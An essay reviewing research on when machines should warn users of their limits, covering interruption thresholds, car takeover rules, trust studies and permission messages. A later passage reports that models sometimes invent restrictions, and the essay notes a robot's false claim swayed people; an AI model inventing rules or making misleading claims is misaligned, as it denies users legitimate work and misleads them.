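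Each of these experiments took place in a single session, which is too short to show whether people stop reading a warning after seeing it every day for a year. Records of real conversations cover longer use, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they show what users write next, not most of what users believe or later decide. A firm could get better evidence from its own system by measuring how often people supply the missing file after a message, and whether that rate falls over the months.

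## When should the warning come?

An early warning leaves the user time to add a file, move a deadline or do the job another way. But early in a task the system has little evidence of whether it will succeed, so more of its warnings will turn out to be unnecessary. Its estimate improves as the task goes on, but a later warning prevents less wasted work.

The conflict arises mainly when the system has to estimate the shortage. If an agent has searched the Invoices folder and found nothing after September, waiting won't make it any surer, so it should tell the owner straight away. But if it has to estimate whether the money will last until the job is finished, every hour of work gives it more evidence and uses up more of the money.

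### A rule for interrupting

Suppose that a system can either interrupt its user now or say nothing. Let p be the chance that it will fall short. C is the cost of a needless interruption, and L is the loss that a warning now would prevent, after subtracting the time the user spends dealing with it. Silence costs pL on average, because the loss occurs only if the system falls short. A warning costs (1 − p)C on average, because it is needless only if the system would have managed. The system should therefore warn when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

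p > C / (C + L)

The table applies this to an invented case in which a needless interruption costs the user 5 minutes.

| Loss that a warning now would prevent | Warn if the chance of falling short is above |
|---|---|
| 480 minutes | 1% |
| 60 minutes | 8% |
| 10 minutes | 33% |
| 5 minutes | 50% |

The chance of failure needed to justify a warning rises as the deadline approaches, because a later warning can save less time. A 10 percent chance justifies an interruption when an hour is at stake, but a 25 percent chance does not when only ten minutes are. If a designer sets one threshold for the whole task, the system will either miss useful warnings early on or interrupt needlessly near the end.

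The rule is only an illustration, and its biggest omission is the option of waiting. It compares warning now with never warning, but a system can often warn ten minutes later, when it knows more. Suppose the system has a 20 percent chance of falling short, an immediate warning would save 60 minutes if it does, and a needless warning wastes 5. Warning now then saves 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 5 = 8 minutes on average. If the system could find out for certain by waiting, and a warning could still save 50 minutes, waiting would save 0.2 × 50 = 10 minutes on average and nobody would get a needless warning. If the later warning could save only 30 minutes, waiting would save 6 on average, and the system should warn now. In this example, waiting is better as long as the delay loses less than 20 of the 60 minutes a warning could save.

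The rule also needs a well-calibrated value of p, and agents often estimate their own time and costs too poorly to provide one. It assumes that the user will act on the message. It also measures everything in minutes, which is reasonable for a spreadsheet but not for a car heading towards a stationary lorry.

### Handing a car back to its driver

Researchers have studied the timing of warnings most thoroughly in automated driving. A takeover request is the vehicle's signal that the driver must resume control, for example because a sensor has failed or the lane markings have ended. The time budget is the time between the request and the moment when the automation can no longer handle the situation. Takeover time runs from the request, or from the hazard if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

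In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To explain this range, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
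|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Sound instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |
| Vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

The figures for sound and vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Another meta-analysis, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, covers 42 papers and sorts non-driving activities by their demands on the driver's eyes, ears, hands and mind.

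Drivers who were given more time took longer to take over, probably because they used the extra seconds to check the mirrors and settle into a driving position. The slowest average in the collection came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. But an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found that longer time budgets went with better takeovers, and several studies found that drivers with little time reacted fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. A manufacturer could therefore shorten takeover times by warning drivers too late.

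The average of 2.72 seconds also doesn't show that three seconds is enough. Collisions depend on the slowest drivers, and a driver who never responds has no takeover time to include in an average. Only five of the studies used a real car. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues say their results can't support a general guideline on safe time budgets. One earlier review they describe concluded that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, and another concluded that 10 seconds was adequate.

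### What the car does if nobody answers

Regulators had to choose a figure anyway. United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. It calls a takeover request a "transition demand", and the required timing depends on how much notice the system has:

- **Planned events**, such as the motorway exit. The demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds.
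- **Unplanned events**, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. The demand must come as soon as the system detects them.
- **Failures** that prevent the system from meeting the regulation. The demand must again come immediately on detection.

The car keeps driving itself during the demand. It must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop with a "minimum risk manoeuvre". This manoeuvre must not begin until at least 10 seconds after the demand began, but after a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit, it may begin at once.

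These rules imply a minimum notice for planned events. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 361 metres in 10 seconds. The regulation normally limits braking in the manoeuvre to 4 metres per second squared, so stopping takes another 163 metres and 9 seconds. If the car holds its speed until it starts to brake, the demand must come at least 19 seconds and 524 metres before the exit. Nineteen seconds is about seven times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis, so most drivers would have the car under control long before it began to stop.

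The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available before any demand, using signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If fewer than two of these signs have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, the car gives a distinctive warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand. Leaving the seat for more than a second also triggers a demand. When a demand begins, the car must shut off any film or game on its built-in screens, but it cannot shut off a phone in the driver's hand, which in the meta-analysis delayed drivers by more than a second.

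The timings above come from the version of Regulation No. 157 that took effect in January 2023. *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022), on the vehicle-rule tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, summarises four later supplements but mentions no change to the timing of demands. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exclude lane-keeping systems approved under those rules from Regulation No. 157, so the ten-second minimum may not apply to every future car.

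The fallback is probably the part of this that transfers best to other machines. The car can stop by itself, so a missed warning need not end in a crash. When a collision is imminent, the system must brake or steer by itself instead of relying on the driver to react in time.

### Trust follows late

Timing also affects trust when a machine fails. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), people worked with a robot that had several autonomy modes, and its reliability dropped during the task. The drops affected their trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how well they thought they had done themselves. Their trust was more closely tied to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

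A second experiment, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013), measured trust both during and after the run. People lost trust when the robot became unreliable early on, but the measurements taken after the run did not show the loss. Most studies of trust use a questionnaire at the end, so they may miss both the damage from an early failure and the benefit of a warning before it.

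Trust also had inertia, in that it lagged behind the robot's reliability. An operator therefore trusts a machine too much just after it starts to fail and too little just after it recovers. A prompt warning would matter most just after the failure starts, and a prompt message that the sensor is working again just after the recovery, though few designers seem to give this second message much thought.

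In the same experiment, showing people the robot's confidence changed how they divided control with it, independently of their trust. This is encouraging for warnings, because an operator can take over the steering before revising their opinion of the robot.

### The moment of the next decision

A machine that has failed someone can explain itself at once or wait until it next needs their cooperation. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016) compared the two in an online simulation of an office. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. Then a fire alarm went off, and the participant had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to a different exit about the same distance away.

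The analysis covered 319 people in eight groups. With no message, 71 percent followed the robot that had taken the direct route, and 24 percent followed the one that had wandered. In other groups, the wandering robot showed a message in a speech bubble. An apology or a promise to do better "next time", given on arrival at the meeting room, did not significantly increase the number who followed. The same apology, or a promise to do better "this time", did increase it significantly when given during the emergency. An empty speech bubble had no significant effect, so people were not just responding to something new on the screen.

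The title slightly overstates the result. The late promise worked significantly better than the early one, but the difference between the late and early apologies was not significant (p = 0.089). The groups that got a message were also small, with 25 to 41 people each. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" is weak because there may not be one.

Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, repeated the experiment and varied the conditions.

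| Timing of the message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| Right after the mistake | 22.6% |
| During the emergency, left on screen | 69.7% |
| During the emergency, shown for 5 seconds | 67.7% |
| During the emergency, shown for 3 seconds | 53.3% |
| Right after the mistake, with no emergency | 41.7% |
| When leaving the building, with no emergency | 50.0% |

The large gap between early and late messages appeared again. But Wagner worked on both experiments, and both used the same kind of simulated evacuation, so this is not an independent replication. Without an emergency, the gap shrank to 8 percentage points and was no longer significant. Most office work involves no emergency, so the large effect is unlikely to carry over to it.

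The researchers may also have widened the gap by excluding 234 of the 558 participants, who failed to identify the robot's message afterwards. When the late message stayed on screen, people who followed the robot could see it for longer than people who walked away, so those who walked away were probably more likely to fail the check and be excluded. This is less of a concern with the 5-second message, which disappeared for everyone and produced almost the same result. I expect a fairer analysis would still show some of the gap, though perhaps not all 47 points.

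Robinette and colleagues also had the robot tell one group during the emergency, "This exit is closer." This made people significantly more likely to follow it, although the exit was no closer than the marked one. A short message at the moment of decision can therefore influence people whether or not it is true. This is a reason to put a warning about missing data where the reader decides whether to use the result. It is also a reason to be cautious about apologies and reassurances, because the message worked even though the robot had shown no sign of having become a better guide.

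### When most warnings are needless

Under the threshold rule, a system that warns whenever the chance of falling short reaches 8 percent will be wrong about 12 times in 13 in cases right at that threshold. Each of those warnings is worth sending if the user takes every one seriously, but people who get many false alarms tend not to.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured this in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, where participants had to deal with alarms while doing another demanding task. About 90 percent responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected the alarms to be real, and the others tended to answer all of them or none. Someone who expects one alarm in four to be real, and can't tell which, will answer about a quarter of the alarms and so miss about three-quarters of the real ones.

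False alarms do less damage when people can check them. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 automatic alerts about aircraft on converging paths, of which 45 percent were false. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false alerts, but there was no sign that they ignored true alerts or reacted to them more slowly. They had the aircraft on their own screens and often acted before the alert. Similarly, the owner of a small firm can open the folder to check a claim that the October file is missing. A claim that the agent "may run out of budget" is much harder to check, so it is probably more like the laboratory alarms.

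Designers can include this damage in the threshold by raising C. Suppose each needless warning makes the user 5 percentage points less likely to act on a later one that would save 60 minutes. That loses another 3 minutes on average, so C rises from 5 to 8 minutes, and the threshold for a one-hour loss rises from 8 to 12 percent.

They can also make some warnings less disruptive. A line in a status panel might take the user half a minute to read, so with an hour at stake it would be worth showing at a risk of about 1 percent. The system can then keep interruptions for risks above the higher threshold. The car regulation uses a similar sequence, with a distinctive warning for an inattentive driver, then a demand, then a more insistent demand. However, nobody may be looking at the status panel, as on the Royal Majesty.

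### An agent that works through the night

Unlike an automated car, an agent that runs for hours without supervision has no driver it can alert within 10 seconds. Its warning is often useful only if it comes before the user leaves, which may be long before the work is due.

Suppose someone starts an eight-hour job at six in the evening and wants the result in the morning. If the agent asks about a missing password at five past six, while she is still at her desk, she can answer in a minute. If it asks at two in the morning, it must either wake her or lose the rest of the night. A needless question takes 5 minutes and getting stuck could waste 480, so under the rule the agent should ask while she is still there if the chance of getting stuck is above about 1 percent. After she has gone, a message that she won't read until eight prevents almost none of the loss, however sure the agent is that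 it will get stuck.

An agent should therefore check for problems at the start, even if that means doing the work in an odd order. Before it begins the long part, it can open every file it expects to need, test each login, run a small sample of the job and compare the cost with the budget. It can then ask about some problems in the first few minutes instead of discovering them later. These checks work for missing files and dead connections, but less well for time and money, where the evidence arrives only as the work proceeds. Requests for permission are more complicated, since the user may not be the person who can grant it.

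Repeated checks during the night create false alarms. Lin and colleagues found false alarm rates of 6.6 percent of checks for GPT-5.2 Instant and 2.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. If the errors were independent, a successful job with 20 checks would produce at least one false alarm 74 percent of the time with GPT-5.2 Instant and 36 percent of the time with Claude Opus 4.7. Errors within one run are probably related, so the real figures may be lower, but a developer should still hesitate before letting every alarm send a message to somebody's phone. Requiring two alarms in a row would remove some of the false ones but would delay the warning by one check.

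When nobody answers, the agent needs a fallback like the car's minimum risk manoeuvre. Often it can stop, save its work and wait, or continue with parts of the job that don't depend on the missing item. But stopping is only safe at certain points, and not between cancelling one flight and booking the next. The user could also decide in the evening what the agent should do if nobody answers, for example that it may spend another 10 pounds but must not guess missing figures.

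When an agent works overnight, hours can also pass between its finding a shortage and anyone deciding what to do about it. A note logged at 2 a.m. is accurate and timely, but by morning it may be buried under several hundred other lines. The evacuation experiments suggest, though only by analogy, that the same words would have more effect if the user read them when deciding what to do. The agent should keep the original entry, with its time, and repeat the shortage at the top of the result that the user opens at eight.

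## Does disclosure lead people to rely on the machine more appropriately?

A disclosure improves reliance if people keep using the machine on tasks where it will succeed and step in where it will fail. How often they step in doesn't measure this, because a warning given on the wrong tasks can reduce reliance as much as an accurate one.

### One hundred tasks

Suppose a machine would succeed on 80 of 100 tasks, and an operator working alone would succeed on 60 percent of any tasks they did. Without warnings, the operator leaves all 100 to the machine. If the machine flags 25 tasks, the operator does those by hand. Accurate flags catch 15 of the machine's 20 failures, while flags placed at random catch only 5.

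| | No flags | Accurate flags | Random flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks left to the machine | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Machine's successes | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Operator's successes | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Total successes | 80 | 85 | 75 |
| Over-reliance (left to the machine, which fails) | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Under-reliance (taken from the machine, which would have succeeded) | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Accurate and random flags both cut reliance by a quarter, but accurate flags lead to five more successes and random flags to five fewer. An experiment that measured only how much people used the machine would get the same result for both.

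If f of the 25 flagged tasks are real failures, the machine succeeds on 55 + f of the other tasks and the operator on 15 of the flagged ones, for a total of 70 + f successes. Flagging beats silence only if f is above 10, so more than 40 percent of the flags must be right. More generally, the operator should take over flagged tasks when the machine's success rate on them is below the operator's.

This assumes that flagged tasks are no harder for a person than the rest. But fog that obscures the camera's view may also obscure the operator's. If the operator then succeeds on only 40 percent of the 25 flagged tasks, the total falls back to 80, and doing those tasks by hand brings no gain.

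### A robot that rates its own chances

Conlon and colleagues tested this kind of choice with 155 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant supervised a simulated robot on a grid of 31 by 8 squares, most of it dark until the robot had explored it. Participants could switch at any time between letting the robot drive and steering it themselves, or they could abort the task. Debris sent the robot into a neighbouring square if it was driving itself, and a crater ended the task.

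Participants began each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they aborted and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Thirty manual moves therefore lost them as many points as aborting, and aborting was better than letting the robot drive if the robot had more than a 60 percent chance of failing.

All participants did one set of tasks without reports and another with them. Some received informed reports based on the robot's self-confidence score, such as "good confidence in navigating to the goal". Others received phrases that the software picked at random. The experimenters also gave some participants a robot that followed its plan and others one that often moved at random. Participants did not know which kind of report or robot they had.

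Failures were significantly less common with informed reports than with none. The paper reports a moderate effect, with a Cramer's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). However, the reported test statistic of 19.8 for 904 tasks gives a V of about 0.15, which is closer to a small effect. Aborted missions increased, perhaps because people learned from the reports which tasks were difficult. Some of the avoided failures may therefore have become abandoned tasks rather than successes, though abandoning a task could still be the right decision under the bonus rules.

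Informed reports hardly changed self-reported trust. Ratings of the robot's capability and reliability were slightly higher, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.25), although the paper's abstract describes "small increases". These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the analysis seems to have counted ratings more than once. It appears to use about 600 ratings, but 155 people rating their trust after each of two sets of tasks would produce only 310. The robot's driving had a much larger effect, with trust at least one standard deviation higher among people whose robot followed its plan.

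The reports most clearly affected how people shared control with the robot. Conlon and colleagues measured this by subtracting the participant's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total, so 30 moves by the robot and 10 by hand would score 0.5. People left significantly less of the driving to the robot after "bad" or "very bad" reports than after "fair", "good" or "very good" ones. They tended to do this even when the reports were random. Participants were therefore willing to act on the robot's reports about itself, but did not reliably detect worthless ones.

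Two features of the experiment make it hard to say how much the informed reports helped. The paper shows the outcomes for random reports but leaves them out of its statistical test, which compares informed reports only with no reports. The robot also calculated its informed reports by simulating a driver that followed the plan so, going by the paper's description, people with the erratic robot got overly optimistic reports even in the informed group. This may have hidden some of the benefit.

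Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, report that self-assessments helped operators recognise when to rely on the robot, which led to better performance, better choices of autonomy level and "increased trust". Conlon's project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both papers under a single study of 155 people, so this does not appear to be a second confirmation. The team's later paper, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, states the claim about trust more firmly, summarising the earlier work as showing "improvements in performance and trust".

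An earlier experiment with the same kind of score adds separate evidence. Israelsen and colleagues had 255 online participants approve or cancel deliveries by the self-driving truck that a motorcycle gang was trying to catch. Participants earned money for successful deliveries, paid a heavy penalty if the gang caught a truck they had approved, and paid a light one for cancelling. Those who saw reports on both the expected outcome and the quality of the truck's planning completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups, but their trust was only slightly higher.

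Israelsen and colleagues take the small size of that increase as a sign of reasonable calibration, because the deliveries were difficult and people had no reason to become very trusting. They may be right, but a small effect is weak evidence, since it could equally mean that people paid little attention to the reports when they filled in the questionnaire. To show calibration, an experimenter would have to ask about trust before each delivery and check that trust was higher for the deliveries the truck could complete.

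### Pilots and drivers

Pilots have more experience of automation than online workers do, and a wrong response can cause a crash. In McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. A neural-network decision aid helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its current confidence and how that confidence had changed over time.

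The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, which is important because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite corrections. They estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely as well. This is some of the best evidence for disclosure, because the participants were professionals and the outcome was stalls rather than questionnaire scores. But both groups received some information about the aid's limits, so the experiment shows that a changing, specific disclosure is better than a general one, not how either compares with no disclosure.

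Research on drivers does compare disclosure with no disclosure. Helldin and colleagues (2013) used a driving simulator in which an automated car drove through snow. One group saw seven bars on the instrument panel that showed how able the car was to keep driving itself. Compared with drivers who didn't have the bars, this group took over faster when they needed to, spent more time on things other than driving, and trusted the car less.

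Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, found a similar change in behaviour but the opposite change in trust. Participants did other tasks while a simulated car drove, and a symbol showed them when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the symbol had a longer time to collision (the time left before the car would hit something). They also understood better what was happening and that the automation could fail, and they rated the system higher for trust and acceptance.

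The two designs may explain part of the disagreement. In Beller and colleagues' experiment, each participant drove both with and without the symbol and could see what it added, while Helldin's participants saw only one version. If a symbol appears only at uncertain moments, its absence may also reassure drivers, whereas a row of bars constantly reminds them that the car has limits. There is little direct evidence for either explanation.

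Watching an uncertainty display also takes effort. In the driving-simulator study *Automation Transparency*, information about several levels of uncertainty helped people calibrate their trust and take over driving more safely, and their eye movements followed the level shown. But the visual display significantly increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks. This conflicts with Helldin's finding that the bars left drivers freer to do other things. If people have to keep checking a display, they may lose much of the benefit of automation even when their takeovers improve.

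In another simulator study, drivers saw separate uncertainties for different functions of the car. The effect on takeovers depended on driving experience, and less experienced drivers benefited most. In interviews, drivers said the extra workload was a major obstacle. The instructor pilots' results show that experts can benefit too. An experienced driver may already know which conditions are difficult for a car, but even an experienced pilot needs a display to see a neural network's confidence.

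One way to reduce the effort is to show the information only when the person seems to be relying on the machine too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested prompts of this kind, which improved both trust and team performance, according to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025). That paper also describes a method that predicts whether a confidence cue will change what the person does and shows it only when it would help. This method reduced the number of cues without causing over- or under-reliance.

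### When the machine misjudges itself

If people follow a robot's report whether or not it is accurate, a machine that misjudges itself could do worse than one that reports nothing. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study got about 26 percent right.

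The label was accurate on eight puzzles, where the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. It was misleading on seven, and the AI's confidence was medium on the other five. After the advice, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with accurate labels and by 2 points on those with misleading labels. The researchers' score for appropriate reliance, which roughly measures how often people benefited from following or rejecting the advice, was 0.47 with accurate labels and 0.25 with misleading ones.

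The AI did more harm when it expressed too little confidence than when it expressed too much. When it gave the right answer with low confidence, people who had been wrong at first mostly stayed wrong. On an index where 1 means people rejected and accepted good advice equally often, and higher values mean more rejection, they scored 6.29, compared with 0.54 when the AI was right and confident. When the AI was wrong but confident, people who had started with the right answer still kept it more often than they gave it up. A machine that reports a limit it does not have can therefore lead its user to reject a good answer, which is an argument against adding warnings just to be safe.

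The study has no condition without labels, so it can't show whether misleading confidence is worse than none. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the 18-point difference may come from which puzzles received each kind of label. Accurate confidence may not always be best. Fregosi and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), which suggests that exaggerated confidence can sometimes improve people's performance. Exaggeration could help when people reject too much good advice, but it would mislead them whenever the advice was bad.

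Warmsley and colleagues compared two image classifiers that were each right 80 percent of the time but differed in how well they predicted their own errors. One used the probability it had assigned to its chosen label as its confidence, which is often high for wrong labels. The other had a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was right. For each of 50 pictures, the classifier displayed either "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance", and participants had five seconds to decide whether to label the picture themselves. Afterwards, they saw the classifier's label and confidence and rated their overall trust in the classifier.

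When the machine assessed itself better, people were less likely to rely on it too much or too little, and team performance was about 5 percent higher. Trust was about 34 percent higher in the first round of the experiment and about 40 percent higher overall. These are large differences for two machines with the same accuracy. But each round had only eight participants, all recruited at the laboratories where the researchers worked, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The machine with the worse self-assessment also asked for help at the wrong moments, which could easily have annoyed people. The result shows that accurate requests for help lead to more trust than inaccurate ones, but not how either compares with never asking for help.

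Warmsley and colleagues modelled their experiment on an earlier one, which found that showing a classifier's confidence did not increase trust. The earlier experiment compared three displays of confidence with an interface that showed none. People usually preferred the displays, but their trust depended mainly on how well the classifier performed. Warmsley and colleagues suspect that the displays failed to increase trust because they showed the same poorly calibrated probabilities that their own weaker machine used. Their results fit that explanation, but a group of eight people is too small to confirm it.

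One experiment had a less encouraging result. Its image model gave low confidence to pictures of kinds it had never been trained to classify. People thought better of how the model worked, but they decided faster and performed worse. When a machine reports gaps in its training, people may find it so reassuring that they check its work less carefully, though the evidence here is only a single experiment.

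### Does admitting limits cost trust or earn it?

The table lists the experiments that measured both people's opinion of the machine and their behavior. "Silence" means the comparison group received no information about the machine's confidence.

| Experiment | Compared with | Opinion of the machine | Behaviour and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israelsen and colleagues, delivery truck | Silence | Slightly higher trust | More deliveries completed |
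| Conlon and colleagues, grid robot | Silence | No significant change in trust | Fewer failures, more aborted tasks |
| McGuirl and Sarter, icing aid | Overall reliability only | More precise estimate of its accuracy | Fewer stalls |
| Helldin and colleagues, car in snow | Silence | Lower trust | Faster takeovers |
| Beller and colleagues, car with symbol | Silence | Higher trust | More time to collision |
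| Warmsley and colleagues, image classifier | Poor self-assessment | Higher trust | Less over- and under-reliance |
| Fregosi and colleagues, logic puzzles | Misleading confidence | Slightly more useful | Larger gain in accuracy |

Admitting limits can lower users' trust, but the loss seems to be mostly in the uncertain answer. Helldin's drivers trusted the car less when it disclosed its limits, and in the experiments on wording, people who read about the risks of language models trusted them less. In the puzzle study, participants rated the usefulness of low-confidence advice at 1.87 out of 4 and high-confidence advice at 2.48. Averaged over high and low labels, however, the same people found accurate labels slightly more useful than misleading ones, at 2.21 against 2.09. Of the four comparisons between disclosure and silence in the table, only Helldin's found lower trust, and those drivers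 may have been right to trust the car less in snow.

More studies support the opposite hope, that honesty earns trust, but the evidence for it is not much stronger. Two of the comparisons between disclosure and silence found higher trust with disclosure, and one of those increases was slight. The largest gain, in the classifier experiment, was over a machine whose self-assessments were inaccurate. A company can reasonably expect accurate disclosures to do its reputation little harm, but not to make a mediocre product popular, because in Conlon's experiment the machine's actual performance affected trust much more than its reports did.

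A single trust score may also be the wrong measure. In the 100-task example, an operator who knows the machine well should expect it to succeed on 80 percent of tasks. With accurate flags, the operator should instead expect it to succeed on 70 of the 75 unflagged tasks (93 percent) and 10 of the 25 flagged ones (40 percent), which still averages 80 percent over all 100 tasks. Disclosure could therefore calibrate the operator's trust perfectly without changing the average, and a questionnaire at the end of the session would show no effect.

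The best-supported claim is that disclosure can improve reliance whatever happens to trust. In the two experiments with drivers, trust rose in one and fell in the other, but drivers responded better to trouble in both. Conlon's participants changed how much they let the robot drive without reporting significantly more trust. Desai and colleagues' confidence display and the first-person hedges in the medical-question experiment also changed reliance separately from trust.

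However, the improvement depends on the information being accurate and on people having a good alternative. Participants also followed random reports about the robot, and they rejected right answers to puzzles when the AI sounded unsure. A more cautious claim is that disclosure quite easily changes how much people rely on a machine, and that the accuracy of the machine's self-assessment largely determines whether the change is appropriate. This would also explain why confidence figures both helped and misled people in the income-prediction experiment.

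### Why the results differ

The experiments rewarded different kinds of caution. The truck's supervisors were penalized heavily for approving a delivery that failed, so a warning gave them a good reason to cancel. Conlon's participants were penalized for every move they made by hand, which discouraged them from taking over unless the report was bad. In Warmsley's task, an unnecessary intervention carried the same penalty as a missed error. People might well respond differently to the same message in each of these settings. The failures were also simulated and could not injure anyone.

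Participants also differed in how easily they could learn whether the reports were accurate. The classifier's users saw its label and an updated team score after each of 50 pictures, so they could learn fairly quickly whether to believe "I Do Not Need Assistance". Conlon's participants saw a handful of reports on tasks of varying difficulty, and a robot with a good report could still fall into a crater. They may have followed random reports because they had too little experience to reject them, and some would probably have stopped paying attention to the reports if they had done hundreds of tasks.

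Conlon and colleagues tested only simple, short tasks, in which a report had little time to go out of date. Their later paper on robots that update their reports includes a small demonstration with a human supervisor but no experiment comparing updated reports with fixed ones. The experiment with pilots is better evidence for updating, because the display changed during the flight and pilots used it to reconsider a decision they had already made.

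Hardly any of these studies tested a machine that reported a lack of data, time, hardware or permission. The robot reported "bad confidence", the cars showed bars or a symbol, and the classifier asked for help without giving a reason. A few studies came closer. A low score for the truck's planning quality could indicate too little computation. The snow in Helldin's simulator was a likely cause of the car's difficulties, but drivers could see it through the windscreen. The display with a separate uncertainty for each function showed drivers which one was in doubt. None of the experiments included a machine that lacked permission.

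Naming the shortage could change the outcome of the 100-task example. Suppose the 15 real failures among the 25 flagged tasks all come from missing files, and the message names each file. If the operator adds the files and the machine completes 12 of those 15 tasks, as well as the 10 it had flagged needlessly, the total rises to 92. Reliance has not fallen, because the operator has left all 100 tasks to the machine. Participants in these experiments could take over, cancel, or accept or reject an answer, but they could not give the machine what it lacked.

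## What should a machine say when it may not use private data?

A missing permission can be the easiest shortage to fix, because sometimes the user only has to press a button. But unlike a dusty lens, a missing permission may be deliberate. A patient may have good reasons for keeping a hospital robot out of her room, and a message should not treat her refusal as a fault to repair.

### Who could give permission?

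An assistant can lack permission for four reasons, and each calls for a different message. The examples are invented.

| Reason | Situation | Message |
|---|---|---|
| The user has not given it | A trip planner has no access to the user's calendar | "I planned this without your calendar, so the dates may clash with your appointments. You can tell me when you are busy, or let me read your calendar for June." |
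| The employer's policy forbids it | An agent drafting a budget may not open salary files | "Company policy doesn't let me open salary files, so the staff costs are blank. The personnel department decides on exceptions." |
| The law forbids it | A recruiter wants applicants' medical histories, in a country that bars employers from asking before a job offer | "The law doesn't allow us to ask about health before a job offer. This shortlist uses qualifications and experience only." |
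| The data belong to someone else | An agent arranging a meeting can't see a colleague's calendar | "I can't see Priya's calendar, so I don't know if she is free on Tuesday. You could ask her." |

All four messages state what is missing from the result, but only the trip planner asks the user for access, because the user has the right to share the calendar. If the budget agent asked an employee to "grant access" to the salary files, it would invite him to get round the policy. The recruiter's message offers no way to get the data, since neither the recruiter nor the agent's developer can waive the law.

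More than one reason can apply at once. A medical secretary may ask an agent for a lookup that the patient hasn't permitted and that hospital policy forbids anyway. Telling her to get the patient's permission would waste time, so the agent should cite the policy, which would still block the lookup if the patient agreed.

Often the agent can't tell which reason applies, because all four may produce the same "access denied" message. Since models sometimes invent restrictions or pass on redacted values as answers, the software that refuses the request should also return the reason and identify who can change the decision. Without that information, the agent should tell the user, "I was refused access and don't know why."

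### When the message reveals the secret

Suppose a manager asks a personnel assistant why Sam has been away. The reply "I'm not allowed to open Sam's occupational-health file" protects the contents of the file but reveals that Sam has one.

If 10 of the firm's 200 employees have such a file, the manager's estimate for Sam should start at 5 percent. If the assistant refuses only when a file exists, and otherwise replies "no file found", a refusal raises the estimate to 100 percent. An inconsistent assistant might also refuse for 19 of the 190 employees without a file. A refusal would then place Sam among 29 people, 10 of whom have a file, so the estimate would still rise to 34 percent. It stays at 5 percent only if the assistant refuses every such request in the same words, such as "I can't look up health information about employees."

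The assistant should check permission before it searches. If the software refuses the request first, the model gets no information about whether the file exists, so it can't reveal this later in the conversation. The assistant should also be careful with file names, because "I couldn't open divorce_settlement.pdf" may reveal as much as the document. Stating how many messages from a doctor it left out of a summary may be just as revealing.

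This conflicts with the advice to be specific about what is missing. The agent that reconciled nine months of invoices could name the missing months because the accounts belonged to the person reading the message. When readers aren't allowed to see the data, an assistant can describe what it did use: "This summary covers only documents that the whole team can read." That sentence is true whether or not any private documents exist. But readers can't tell whether anything important is missing, and there may be no way to tell them without revealing the secret.

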